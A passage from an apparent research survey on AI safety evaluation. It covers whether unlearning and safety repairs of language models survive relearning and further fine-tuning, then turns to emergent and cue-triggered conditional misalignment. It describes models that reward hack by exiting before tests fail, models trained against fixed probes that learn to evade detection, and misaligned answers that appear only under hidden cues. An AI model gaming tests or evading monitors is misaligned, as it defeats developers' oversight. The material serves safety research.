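It helps to minimise the information that a relearning test adds, but a researcher still needs to know how much the remaining information contributes to the model's gain. The natural control is a model that never learned the material, given the same relearning test. Phi-1.5 served as such a model in the fictitious-author experiment. A full test would compare its gain with an unlearned model's.

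A hypothetical example shows how to read the result:

| Model | Before further training | After the same further training |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 30% | 62% |
| Never learned | 40% | 44% |

The difference in final scores, 18 points, is a better estimate of surviving knowledge than the difference in gains. The unlearned model gains 32 points and the other gains 4, a difference of 28, but the unlearned model started ten points below a model with no knowledge. Unlearning had probably damaged its ability to take tests, so regaining those ten points isn't evidence that it kept any knowledge of biology. Researchers should repeat the comparison after different amounts of training, because both models will eventually learn the material if the training data contains it.

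The same reasoning gives a rough check on the 2024 result. If exam technique alone earns about 40% on these questions, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models suggest, it could account for about 10 of the 32.5 points the RMU model regained. Five examples from outside the removed set can't have taught the model enough biology to explain the remaining 20-plus points. This check compares different models, so it can't replace the control.

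O'Brien and colleagues ran part of the control when they checked whether their filtered models scored poorly because they had been trained on too few multiple-choice questions. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 exam-style documents without dangerous biology. On the 868 harder-to-guess questions, both gained only about two points. Practice with the format therefore helps only slightly when a model can already answer multiple-choice questions, but it may help much more when unlearning has damaged that ability.

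### Resistance through collapse

A relearning test can also make a broken model look secure. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to an 8-billion-weight Llama model and ran relearning tests on 11 of the resulting models. It grouped the models by how much unlearning had changed their weights' influence on predictions for three kinds of text: the removed material, related material the model should keep, and ordinary Wikipedia text.

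| State of the model | Methods | Accuracy regained on the removed material |
|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Changed but still working | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Collapsed | GA, GD, LoKU+FILA | 0.0 to 1.2 points |

The last column alone is a misleading measure of resistance. The first group looks very resistant because it had lost almost nothing and so regained nothing. The third also looks very resistant, but it could barely predict ordinary text. The gradient ascent model (GA) lost 55% of its accuracy on the removed material and 57% on related subjects, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose roughly a thousandfold.

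A small gain on relearning is therefore good evidence only if the model had forgotten the material and still works in other respects. Comparison with a control model that never learned the material would also reveal the collapse, since an intact model without the knowledge should learn it at a normal rate.

An overall exam score can detect a collapse like GA's but may miss damage to subjects related to the removed one. Relative to original levels, RMU reduced accuracy by 48% on the removed material and by 28% on three related MMLU subjects, including virology and computer security. Because those three are a small part of the 57-subject exam, a developer could report nearly unchanged general knowledge even though the model had become much less useful to a virologist. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore test related subjects separately.

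### Removing the data before training

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, developers could instead keep the model from acquiring it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data with a list of 6,178 technical terms. In the weaker version, they also used a small classifier to check suspicious documents from the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and had no noticeable effect on the model's general knowledge.

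Researchers compared models trained on filtered data with unfiltered models that had undergone circuit breaking, which here scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous biology. Circuit breaking scored closer to chance than filtering did on the harder-to-guess multiple-choice questions, so it was the better method by the usual target of chance-level performance. The order reversed when the researchers trained both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles, because the circuit-broken models quickly recovered their knowledge of dangerous biology and the filtered ones did not improve.

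Of the relearning results here, this one holds up best against Feng and colleagues' objection. The Wikipedia text was unrelated to biology, so it could hardly have taught the models the answers. The same training was also given to the filtered models, which had largely never learned those answers.

The filtered models also withstood direct attempts to teach them the material through 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a large amount. Each run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who could manage that could easily train for longer. Finding good training text may be harder, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

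A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Circuit breaking helps against this, but no combination of defences stopped an attack that both supplied the information and fine-tuned the model. Filtering also seems to work better for precise facts than for tendencies such as writing abusive text, which a model can learn from many sources.

In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), the baseline is the level of performance an attacker tries to reach. Glarou and Jaggi trained models of up to 1 billion weights, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers and counted how many tokens each needed before it could predict unseen medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. A higher count means more work for an attacker.

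Their own method, DETER, filters out the most medical fifth of the training text and also trains against part of it. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting medical text. These are the results for the largest models:

| Method | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered model | Relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1.0 |
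| Filtering followed by RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Unlearning after training added little to filtering, while suppression during training multiplied the attacker's work by 20. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, so the table doesn't show how RMU would compare with filtering on a model trained on unfiltered data. Every model reached the target, and even the 2.09 million tokens needed for DETER are only 0.01% of the text used in its original training.

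These filtered models gave way after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' withstood 305 million. However, the two studies measured different things. A model can get much better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, without learning the specific facts that an exam question requires. The models, subjects and filters also differed. Glarou and Jaggi did test medical questions as well, and on these the largest DETER model still scored lower than the filtered one at the end of a longer attack.

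One of the smaller DETER experiments shows that a score taken before an attack can reveal little about a model's resistance to it. Training algorithms keep running averages of recent adjustments, and DETER normally keeps separate averages for ordinary learning and for suppression. When a model with 113 million weights used shared averages instead, its error on medical papers before the attack was 10.99 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 higher when the averages were separate. Despite this difference, the two versions were about equally resistant to fine-tuning. Matching the unfiltered model took 1.62 times as many tokens with shared averages, and 1.66 times as many with separate ones, as it took for a model trained with filtering alone.

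## Recovered models put through further training

Re-exposure tests are the counterpart of relearning tests for repaired models. Researchers take a model whose safety score has recovered, train it further on harmful or harmless data, and measure whether the unsafe behaviour comes back. People often fine-tune open models after release, so a repair that lasts only until the next round of training may protect few users.

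### Ten examples restore refusal

A few safety examples can restore a model's safety score. After Guo and colleagues trained models on 100 harmless examples, the models answered up to 85.7% of harmful requests. Ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0% for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

Guo and colleagues think harmless fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognise harmful requests but disturbs its last layers, which turn that recognition into a refusal. A few examples can then repair the model because it only has to relearn the final step. In one experiment, they copied the undamaged model's final-layer values into the damaged model at the start of each answer. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing words over complying ones.

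They also forced the damaged models to begin each answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", without retraining them. One Llama model's attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1%, and another's from 85.7% to 34.9%. This is weaker evidence, because a model that couldn't recognise harm might also continue "I'm sorry" with a refusal. Trying the same phrase on harmless requests would help to test that explanation.

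The 0% scores come from one answer to each question in the HEx-PHI set. The published percentages fit a set of 330 questions, so a clean result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.9%. Guo and colleagues didn't train the repaired models again, but their results for undamaged models suggest what would happen. Before the harmless fine-tuning, they had given some models extra safety training:

| Model | Extra safety examples | Attack success before | After 100 harmless examples |
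|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| | 256 | 0.0% | 85.7% |
| | About 10,000 | 0.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| | 256 | 0.0% | 72.4% |
| | About 10,000 | 0.0% | 67.5% |

Extra safety training lowered every score to a perfect 0%, yet three of the four models that received it ended up less safe than the released version after further training. Some of these differences may be noise, since each figure averages only two runs. But none of the models with a perfect score stayed safe after training on 100 harmless examples. A repair that returns such a model exactly to its baseline also restores this fragility.

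### Two training histories with the same score

A repaired model could also be more fragile than one that was never damaged. Testing this requires two models with the same score but different histories. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) created such pairs from Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. They gave one copy of each model safety training on 1,000 examples, and trained the other on 1,000 harmful answers before giving it the same safety training.

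Both copies had average attack success rates below 0.5% at every size, measured on 320 harmful requests with one answer to each. The researchers then trained both copies on the same harmful examples and tested them during training. They repeated the procedure three times for each size. In the table, the gap is the difference between the two copies' scores after subtracting each copy's starting score.

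| Model size | New harmful examples | Safety training only | Harmful training first | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 200 | 18.5% | 25.4% | 6.7 |
| | 800 | 22.9% | 30.1% | 7.0 |
| 4 billion | 200 | 32.9% | 44.8% | 12.1 |
| | 800 | 43.6% | 43.4% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 200 | 43.3% | 47.3% | 4.1 |
| | 800 | 49.5% | 54.4% | 5.0 |

The clearest result is for the 4-billion-weight model after 200 examples, when its two copies were 12 points apart and repeated runs differed by only one to three points. By 800 examples the gap had disappeared, perhaps because both copies had become about as unsafe as this training could make them. A researcher who tested only at 800 examples would have concluded that the earlier harmful training made no difference.

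The result for the largest model is much less certain. At 200 examples the gap was 4.1 points, but the standard deviation between runs was 7 to 8 points. The gap stayed between 3 and 6 points at all five stages of the new training, but those five measurements come from the same three runs, so they are not independent.

The design also leaves other explanations open. All the training stages used the same 1,000 prompts, so the copy with the harmful history was partly relearning old answers. It had also received twice as much training by the time of the first test. A third copy, trained on 1,000 harmless answers before its safety training, would show whether the harmfulness of the earlier data mattered. The experiment also started from models without this safety training, so it only approximates the usual case, in which a safe model is damaged. Even so, two models with near-zero scores can differ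 in how quickly they become unsafe, and Yang and colleagues also found differences in their internal values before the new harmful training began.

### A repair that beat the original

In both of those studies, the starting score was close to zero, so matching it looked like a sensible goal. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) include a case in which the original model already had the fault they wanted to remove. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, exam questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that a senior MIT researcher had chosen a certain wrong option.

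Their exploit rate is how often a model switches to the wrong answer suggested by a hint, on questions it answers correctly without the hint. The original model's rate was 26.1%.

To make the problem worse, the researchers trained the model on 2,000 questions, 80% of which had a hint and an answer that followed it. This raised the exploit rate to 70.3%. They then repaired the damaged model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 other questions that had misleading hints but sound reasoning and correct answers. The rate fell to 5.9%:

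recovered fraction = (70.3 − 5.9) / (70.3 − 26.1) = 64.4 / 44.2 = 1.46

The repair undid 146% of the damage, leaving the model less easily misled than the original. Misleading hints lowered the original model's accuracy from 57.5% to 43.0%, but lowered the repaired model's accuracy only from 57.2% to 51.1%. If the repair had only matched the original, misleading hints would still have misled the model on more than a quarter of the questions it could otherwise answer.

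Whether the repaired model passes also depends on the statistical test. It would fail an equivalence test with a two-point margin because it differs too much from the baseline, even though the difference is an improvement. It would pass a non-inferiority test. However, a model with an exploit rate of 26% would also pass, so researchers would still need an absolute limit on how often hints may mislead the model.

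Reporting the recovered fraction to two decimal places overstates its precision. The original model answered 115 of the 200 test questions correctly without a hint, so its 26.1% exploit rate represents 30 questions. The damaged model answered only 91 correctly. The two exploit rates therefore cover different sets of questions, though this could hardly explain a change from 70.3% to 5.9%.

The repair was less durable than one would expect from its score. When He and colleagues trained the repaired model on 500 more examples of following hints, its exploit rate rose to 7.5%. After 2,000 examples it reached 35.5%, above the original model's 26.1%. Training on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints raised it to 11.1%. A developer could reasonably regard this repair as a success if they planned only harmless fine-tuning, but not if they expected the model to be trained on more examples of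 following hints.

### Insecure code and relapse

The same study tested a model whose bad behaviour had no obvious trigger. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. When a user said they felt bored, for example, it suggested expired medications. Broad harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

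He and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge them. The share of misaligned answers was 1.45% for the original model and 29.5% for the damaged one. Fine-tuning the damaged model on 500 safe answers written by Claude Opus 4.6 reduced its share to 3.83%, which reversed 92% of the increase (a recovered fraction of 0.92).

They then trained the repaired models on insecure code again, and gave the original model the same training. The table includes three other repairs. In prefix fine-tuning, the model learns to follow the beginning of a bad answer with a fixed correction. GRPO and PEARL are forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and learns from their scores.

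| Model | Before further training | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never damaged | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
| Repaired by ordinary fine-tuning | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
| Repaired by prefix fine-tuning | 1.56% | 5.12% | 12.54% |
| Repaired by GRPO | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
| Repaired by PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the repaired model's rate of misaligned answers from 3.83% to 14.82%. The original model started with a lower rate, but after the same training its rate was nearly twice as high as the repaired model's. The repair therefore gave the model some protection that the original lacked, though it did not prevent a serious relapse.

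Scores before further training poorly predicted scores after it. The scores for ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO were less than a point apart before further training and more than eight points apart afterward. The original model and the one repaired by prefix fine-tuning started with almost the same score, but the original finished 14 points worse.

The size of the relapse also depends on the judge. When He and colleagues used another model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, to judge the answers, the original model's starting rate was 13.0% instead of 1.45%. The rate for ordinary fine-tuning went from 12.1% to 13.3% over the 18,000 examples, so most of the relapse disappeared. PEARL's results depended much less on the judge. Its rate stayed at or below 1.4% throughout under each of three alternative judges.

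### Practising recovery from a bad start

PEARL is He and colleagues' own method, and it builds on GRPO. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a judge or a set of rules gives each answer a reward. The algorithm then compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Once a model is mostly repaired, nearly all its answers are good and receive similar rewards, so it learns little from them. It also almost never practices recovering from a bad start to an answer. Further harmful training can make bad starts more common again.

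In PEARL, the researchers collect harmful answers from the damaged model before the repair and cut each one off at a random point within the first 256 tokens. The model being repaired has to continue from these bad starts, and only the text it adds receives a reward and affects the weights. PEARL compares answers only with others that have the same start, because otherwise the easier, clean starts would dominate the training.

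Prefix fine-tuning used the same bad starts but taught a fixed continuation, and the model's misalignment rate rose to 12.54%. So seeing bad starts is not enough to explain PEARL's durability. The model seems to benefit from working out for itself how to recover from them.

PEARL also generates up to three times as many answers per prompt as standard GRPO, which could have given it an unfair advantage. He and colleagues checked this in versions without preliminary fine-tuning. After 18,000 insecure-code examples, GRPO with eight answers per prompt had a misalignment rate of 3.22%. Tripling the number of answers reduced the rate to 1.50%, and tripling it with bad starts reduced the rate to 0.12%. More sampling therefore accounts for much of the improvement, but not all of it.

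PEARL didn't always outperform ordinary fine-tuning. On the misleading-hint task with Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, both methods had exploit rates of about 7.5% after 500 new examples of following hints, but ordinary fine-tuning had the lower rate after 2,000. He et al. suggest that ordinary fine-tuning benefited from training data aimed directly at the hints. This can't be the full explanation, because GPT-OSS-20B was trained on the same kind of data, and there PEARL had the lower exploit rate, at 21.8% against 35.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

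The method also needs a collection of bad answers and a judge that can recognise them. It prepares a model to recover from failures researchers have already found, but it may not help with failures missing from the collection.

### Harmless data undoes a complete recovery

A repaired model can also match the original's score and then fail under training that the original easily withstands. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives an example. The researchers first removed Llama 3 8B Instruct's tendency to refuse using abliteration, a technique that finds and suppresses the internal directions associated with refusal.

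The researchers then tried to make the model safe again without showing it any refusals. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal values, to detect harmful content as the model wrote its answers. They trained the model to shift those values towards what the probes classed as harmless. They kept updating the probes during training, because models trained against fixed probes learned to avoid detection while still giving harmful answers.

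The test used 40 harmful requests and scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. One repaired model scored 0.09, slightly better than the original Llama model's 0.11, so it had fully recovered by the usual criterion. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on 400 harmless conversations. The original model's score hardly changed, at 0.12, while the repaired model's rose to 0.83.

The researchers suggest that the repair may have been a small change to the weights that further training easily overrode, but they haven't tested this. Three other models repaired with probes also lost their safety, so the result isn't due to one unlucky choice of model.

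The same repair held up very well under a different attack. When the researchers applied abliteration again, the original model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.76, while the repaired model's rose only from 0.13 to 0.17. (The starting scores differ slightly from those above because the researchers used another version of the judge.) Someone who tested only abliteration would conclude that the repaired model is far more robust than the original, but testing only harmless fine-tuning would lead to the opposite conclusion.

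Adding harmful data changed the order again. When 20% of the 400 conversations were harmful, the original model scored 0.86 and the repaired model 0.66, where lower is safer. Both had become very unsafe, so the repaired model's advantage matters little in practice. But the repair no longer explains the relapse, since the original model did worse.

### Giving the original model the same training

Testing only the repaired model after further training can't distinguish a weak repair from training that would damage any model. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, studied methods that train a model to give the same answer with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Further training on harmless data appeared to undo some of the improvement, but the same training also made the original model worse, and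 subtracting that change removed most of the apparent relapse.

The same subtraction works for any repair study that includes the original model:

relative relapse = (repaired after − repaired before) − (original after − original before)

A positive result means that the repaired model deteriorated more than the original. A negative one means that it deteriorated less. Applied to the results above, the formula gives very different verdicts:

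| Test | Original or comparison model | Repaired model | Relative relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 insecure-code examples, ordinary fine-tuning | 1.45% → 26.52% | 3.83% → 14.82% | −14.1 points |
| 200 harmful examples, Qwen1.5 4B | 0.2% → 32.9% | 0.0% → 44.8% | +12.1 points |
| 400 harmless conversations, probe training | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.09 → 0.83 | +0.73 |
| 400 conversations, 20% harmful, probe training | 0.11 → 0.86 | 0.09 → 0.66 | −0.18 |

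To attribute a relapse to the repair, researchers therefore need to give both models the same follow-up training, with the same data, number of examples and settings. As with relearning tests, they also need to try several amounts of training, because the models' scores will differ little once both are about as unsafe as the training can make them.

The training settings alone can decide the result. Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. After 100 harmless examples, the released Llama 3.1 8B model had an attack success rate of 75.4% with full fine-tuning and 2.4% with LoRA. After 5,000 examples, the LoRA figure was 44.8%. The probe study used LoRA for its follow-up training, which may partly explain why its original Llama model withstood the harmless conversations so well.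 Full fine-tuning might have damaged both models and made the relative relapse much smaller.

A recovered model can have a relative relapse of zero and still be unsafe after further training, because the original model may be fragile too. If fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raises both models' attack success rates from 0% to 80%, the repair has introduced no new weakness, but researchers shouldn't expect either model to stay safe after fine-tuning. The relative figure only helps them judge the repair, so they also need the final score to judge the risk.

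### How many runs a relapse needs

The relative relapse combines four measurements, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the result is:

standard error = √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄²)

Here each s is the standard error of one measurement. If all four are three points, the standard error of the relative relapse is six points, so an apparent relapse of five points could easily be due to chance.

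Errors of this size are realistic. Fraser and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could move a harmfulness score from 73% to 82%. They also tested the same models five times without retraining them, and the results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. They warn that a researcher's conclusion could depend on whether a model got "lucky" or "unlucky" in a single test. Re-exposure tests are especially prone to this problem because they add another round of fine-tuning.

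In the DANGERLENS results for 200 harmful examples, with three runs per history treated as independent, the 12.1-point gap for the 4-billion-weight model has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The 4.1-point gap for the 7-billion-weight model is smaller than its standard error of 6.2 points, so it could be noise. Researchers would need about 55 runs per history for an 80% chance of detecting a 4.1-point gap in that model, which few laboratories could afford. Using the same random seeds for the two models being compared might reduce the number, if the seeds affect them in similar ways.

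The choice of harmless training data also affects how much safety a model loses. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on two popular sets of questions, first with the original answers and then with answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers reduced its safety much less, and for one set a single pass slightly improved it. A repair could therefore look durable simply because the follow-up data resembled the model's usual writing.

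Further training can improve a repaired model. In He and colleagues' insecure-code experiment, training on 6,000 reasoning examples lowered the misalignment rate from 3.6% to 0.9% in the model repaired by ordinary fine-tuning. Training on more insecure code caused a relapse, which a developer who tested durability only with reasoning data would have missed.

### Side effects that the safety score misses

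Some repaired models get a good safety score because they have stopped working properly. On the misleading-hint task, He and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which trains a model away from its bad answers. On Qwen3-4B, this produced the lowest exploit rate of any repair, with the model choosing the suggested wrong answer only 0.6% of the time, but its accuracy on questions with a hint was only 0.7%.

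Guo and colleagues' quick repair had milder side effects. General knowledge scores mostly stayed stable or improved after they used 50 safety examples to repair models damaged by training on 5,000 harmless ones. But accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, fell by 11 points for one Llama model and 13 for one Qwen model. They didn't test the repaired models for over-refusal, an obvious risk of training on examples of refusing.

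The probe study did test for over-refusal, using the 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. The repaired Llama model that had scored 0.09 for harmfulness refused 6% of them, compared with 3% for the original. The increase is small, but refusals are a poor measure of this model's problems because it rarely refuses anything explicitly. When asked how to make a bomb, one of the repaired models gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken. Others often answered harmful requests with broken text. These answers are harmless and earn a good safety score, but a user with a legitimate question about a sensitive subject could get a similarly useless answer.

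Misleading hints pose a similar difficulty, because some hints in real use are correct. Gupta and colleagues took questions that their models answered wrongly without a hint, and compared hints towards the right answer with hints towards another wrong one. Consistency training reduced the influence of both by about the same amount. The models had learned to give hints less weight, but not to tell good ones from bad. He and colleagues tested only misleading hints, so their repaired model's exploit rate of 5.9% could come from better judgement or from ignoring all hints.

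## Test prompts that resemble the harmful training data

A repaired model can misbehave again without further training if a prompt resembles the original harmful data, because the repair sometimes works only for ordinary prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) use the title of their paper, *Conditional misalignment*, as the name for harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains certain cues.

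### The eight-question test

Dubiński and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that He and colleagues produced with insecure code. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on such code and the model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

Most later studies reuse their test of eight open-ended questions, which include how to make a quick buck, what the model would do as ruler of the world, and what to do about a husband the user has had enough of. Researchers sample 50 or 100 answers to each question, and a judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

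These questions are harmless, unlike the requests used to measure an attack success rate. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also tested emergently misaligned models on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, and saw no strong effect. A developer who tracked only the attack success rate could miss the misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the eight questions are not a neutral sample, because Betley and colleagues picked them after the fact for drawing interesting behaviour from the models. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on these eight but 6% on 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote a broader test of 240 unfinished sentences and found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights.

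Two models with the same rate can also behave badly in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with nearly identical scores on the eight questions often differed greatly across these behaviours. A repaired model could therefore match a baseline rate while misbehaving in ways the baseline model didn't.

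### Recovery after 120 examples

Emergent misalignment at first looked easy to repair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), 120 examples reduced misalignment to 0%. The paper's figure is 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, reducing misalignment to 0.5%.

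Those scores come from 44 questions and a stricter judge than the original test used. On a wider range of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became rarer, but some kinds had not returned to baseline after 180 training steps. The model repaired with health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that health advice mainly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects, while secure code did more to reverse the original training. They also warn that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

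### A coding cue after 10,000 harmless chats

In the 2025 experiments, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts looked like coding tasks, which suggested that context mattered. Dubiński and colleagues later asked whether a repair removes this sensitivity.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless chats. The chats combined user messages from a public Anthropic dataset with answers from GPT-4.1. The researchers asked the eight questions with and without a system prompt, an instruction before the conversation, that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. With the system prompt, the questions were still about topics such as husbands and making money quickly.

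After 10,000 chats, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding cue, about ten times as often as without it. Before any fine-tuning, its rate with the cue was 0%. The failures were concentrated in two of the eight questions. If those two account for all the failures, their average rate was about 1.6%.

Three training runs with 100 answers per question give 2,400 answers, so the two rates represent only about ten misaligned answers with the cue and one without it. In places the paper gives the rate without the cue as 0% or 0.1%, a difference of a few answers at most. The difference between ten and one would be unlikely to arise by chance if the answers were independent, but repeated answers from one model to the same question are not independent.

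The replications make the result more convincing. The pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1, with a second chat dataset, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 even after about 43,000 chats. Other coding cues worked too, such as a note that the user is a professional Python programmer.

None of these experiments used secure code as the repair, as Wang and colleagues did. Secure code gives the model examples of good answers in a coding context, so it might have worked better than the chats on prompts containing the cue.

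### Insecure code diluted with chats

The gap was far larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code and harmless chats in a single round of training. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
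| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the standard test, replacing a tenth of the insecure code with chats seems to remove nearly all the misalignment in GPT-4o. But when the prompts include a cue that resembles the insecure code, the same model gives misaligned answers a quarter of the time. Even a model trained on a mix with 5% insecure code gives some misaligned answers when the cue is present.

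Wang and colleagues had also tried mixtures, and found mild misalignment only once 75% of the code was insecure. This is compatible with Dubiński and colleagues' result because the rest of Wang and colleagues' mixture was secure code, so the models saw both good and bad answers to the same kind of request. In Dubiński and colleagues' mixture, every coding request had a bad answer.

On some of the eight questions, the rate with the cue peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further, an odd pattern that averaging across questions hides. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three mixing levels, and the rates at the peaks and troughs differed too much to be noise.

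Stopping training early may leave a similar weakness. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping at the right moment kept an average of 93% of the coding skill without the misalignment. When given adversarial prompts, however, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained version, though the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 resisted them about as well as a model trained on secure code.

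### Poisonous fish recipes

Code and chat look so different that a model can easily learn to treat them differently. To test a subtler cue, Dubiński and colleagues made a dataset of recipes that all had the same form. The fish and seafood recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, such as oleander leaves in baked cod, and the others were safe. Poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training data.

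The researchers then wrote each of the eight questions in two versions, one of them with a reference to fish or the sea. These are the three results they highlight for GPT-4o after training with 20% poisonous recipes:

| Question | Ordinary version | Fish or sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% (in the maritime industry) |
| Feeling bored | 0% (on a road trip) | 8.7% (on a fishing trip) |
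| Choosing historical dinner guests | 0% | 1.4% (for a seafood dinner) |

Matched pairs are a good design because each question serves as its own control. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, so it hadn't become worse at everything. But if each rate comes from one model's 100 answers, only the fishing-trip gap is too large to explain by chance.

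The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to the ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes. *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) repeated the experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which gave misaligned answers 5.4% of the time without a cue, 17.8% with a marine cue and 25.3% with a sentence about cooking. A standard test would have detected some misalignment in both models but underestimated it.

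### Chat training that doesn't reach agentic tasks

In the experiments so far, researchers deliberately trained models on bad answers. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar problem in a more realistic setting, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models on coding tasks and rewarded programs that passed a set of tests. Some models learned to get the reward by cheating, known as reward hacking, for instance by making a program exit before the tests could fail it. These models then misbehaved in situations unrelated to the coding tasks.

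Anthropic's researchers tried to repair the models with ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, where a model uses tools to carry out a task instead of just answering a question. The recovered fraction is therefore 1 on chat-like tests and as low as 0.3 on agentic ones. The agentic tests contained no deliberately planted cue, but they resembled the coding tasks more than the repair data did.

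A partial replication supports the idea that the choice of test matters this much. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained open models on coding tasks that allowed cheating. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model gave misaligned answers to 2.5% of the questions from the 2025 test but misbehaved 65% of the time in a scenario called Frame Colleague. A GPT-OSS model scored 0% on the 2025 questions and 14% in a scenario about disrupting a monitoring system. These models had undergone no repair, so the figures show how much damage the standard questions can miss but don't measure how well chat training works. The replication also found much less consistent misalignment overall than Anthropic did.

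### Inoculation prompting

MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with inoculation prompting. Developers using this method add an instruction during training that permits or requests the bad behaviour, such as a statement that reward hacking is allowed on this task. The bad answers then fit the instruction, so training has less effect on how the model behaves without it. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the method reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's experiments, and the company has begun using it to train Claude.

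The instruction could become a cue for misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt calling it a malicious, evil assistant. With no system prompt, the model behaved well on the eight questions. It gave misaligned answers when the original system prompt returned, and also when the prompt described it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code reacted this way to the truth-seeking prompt.

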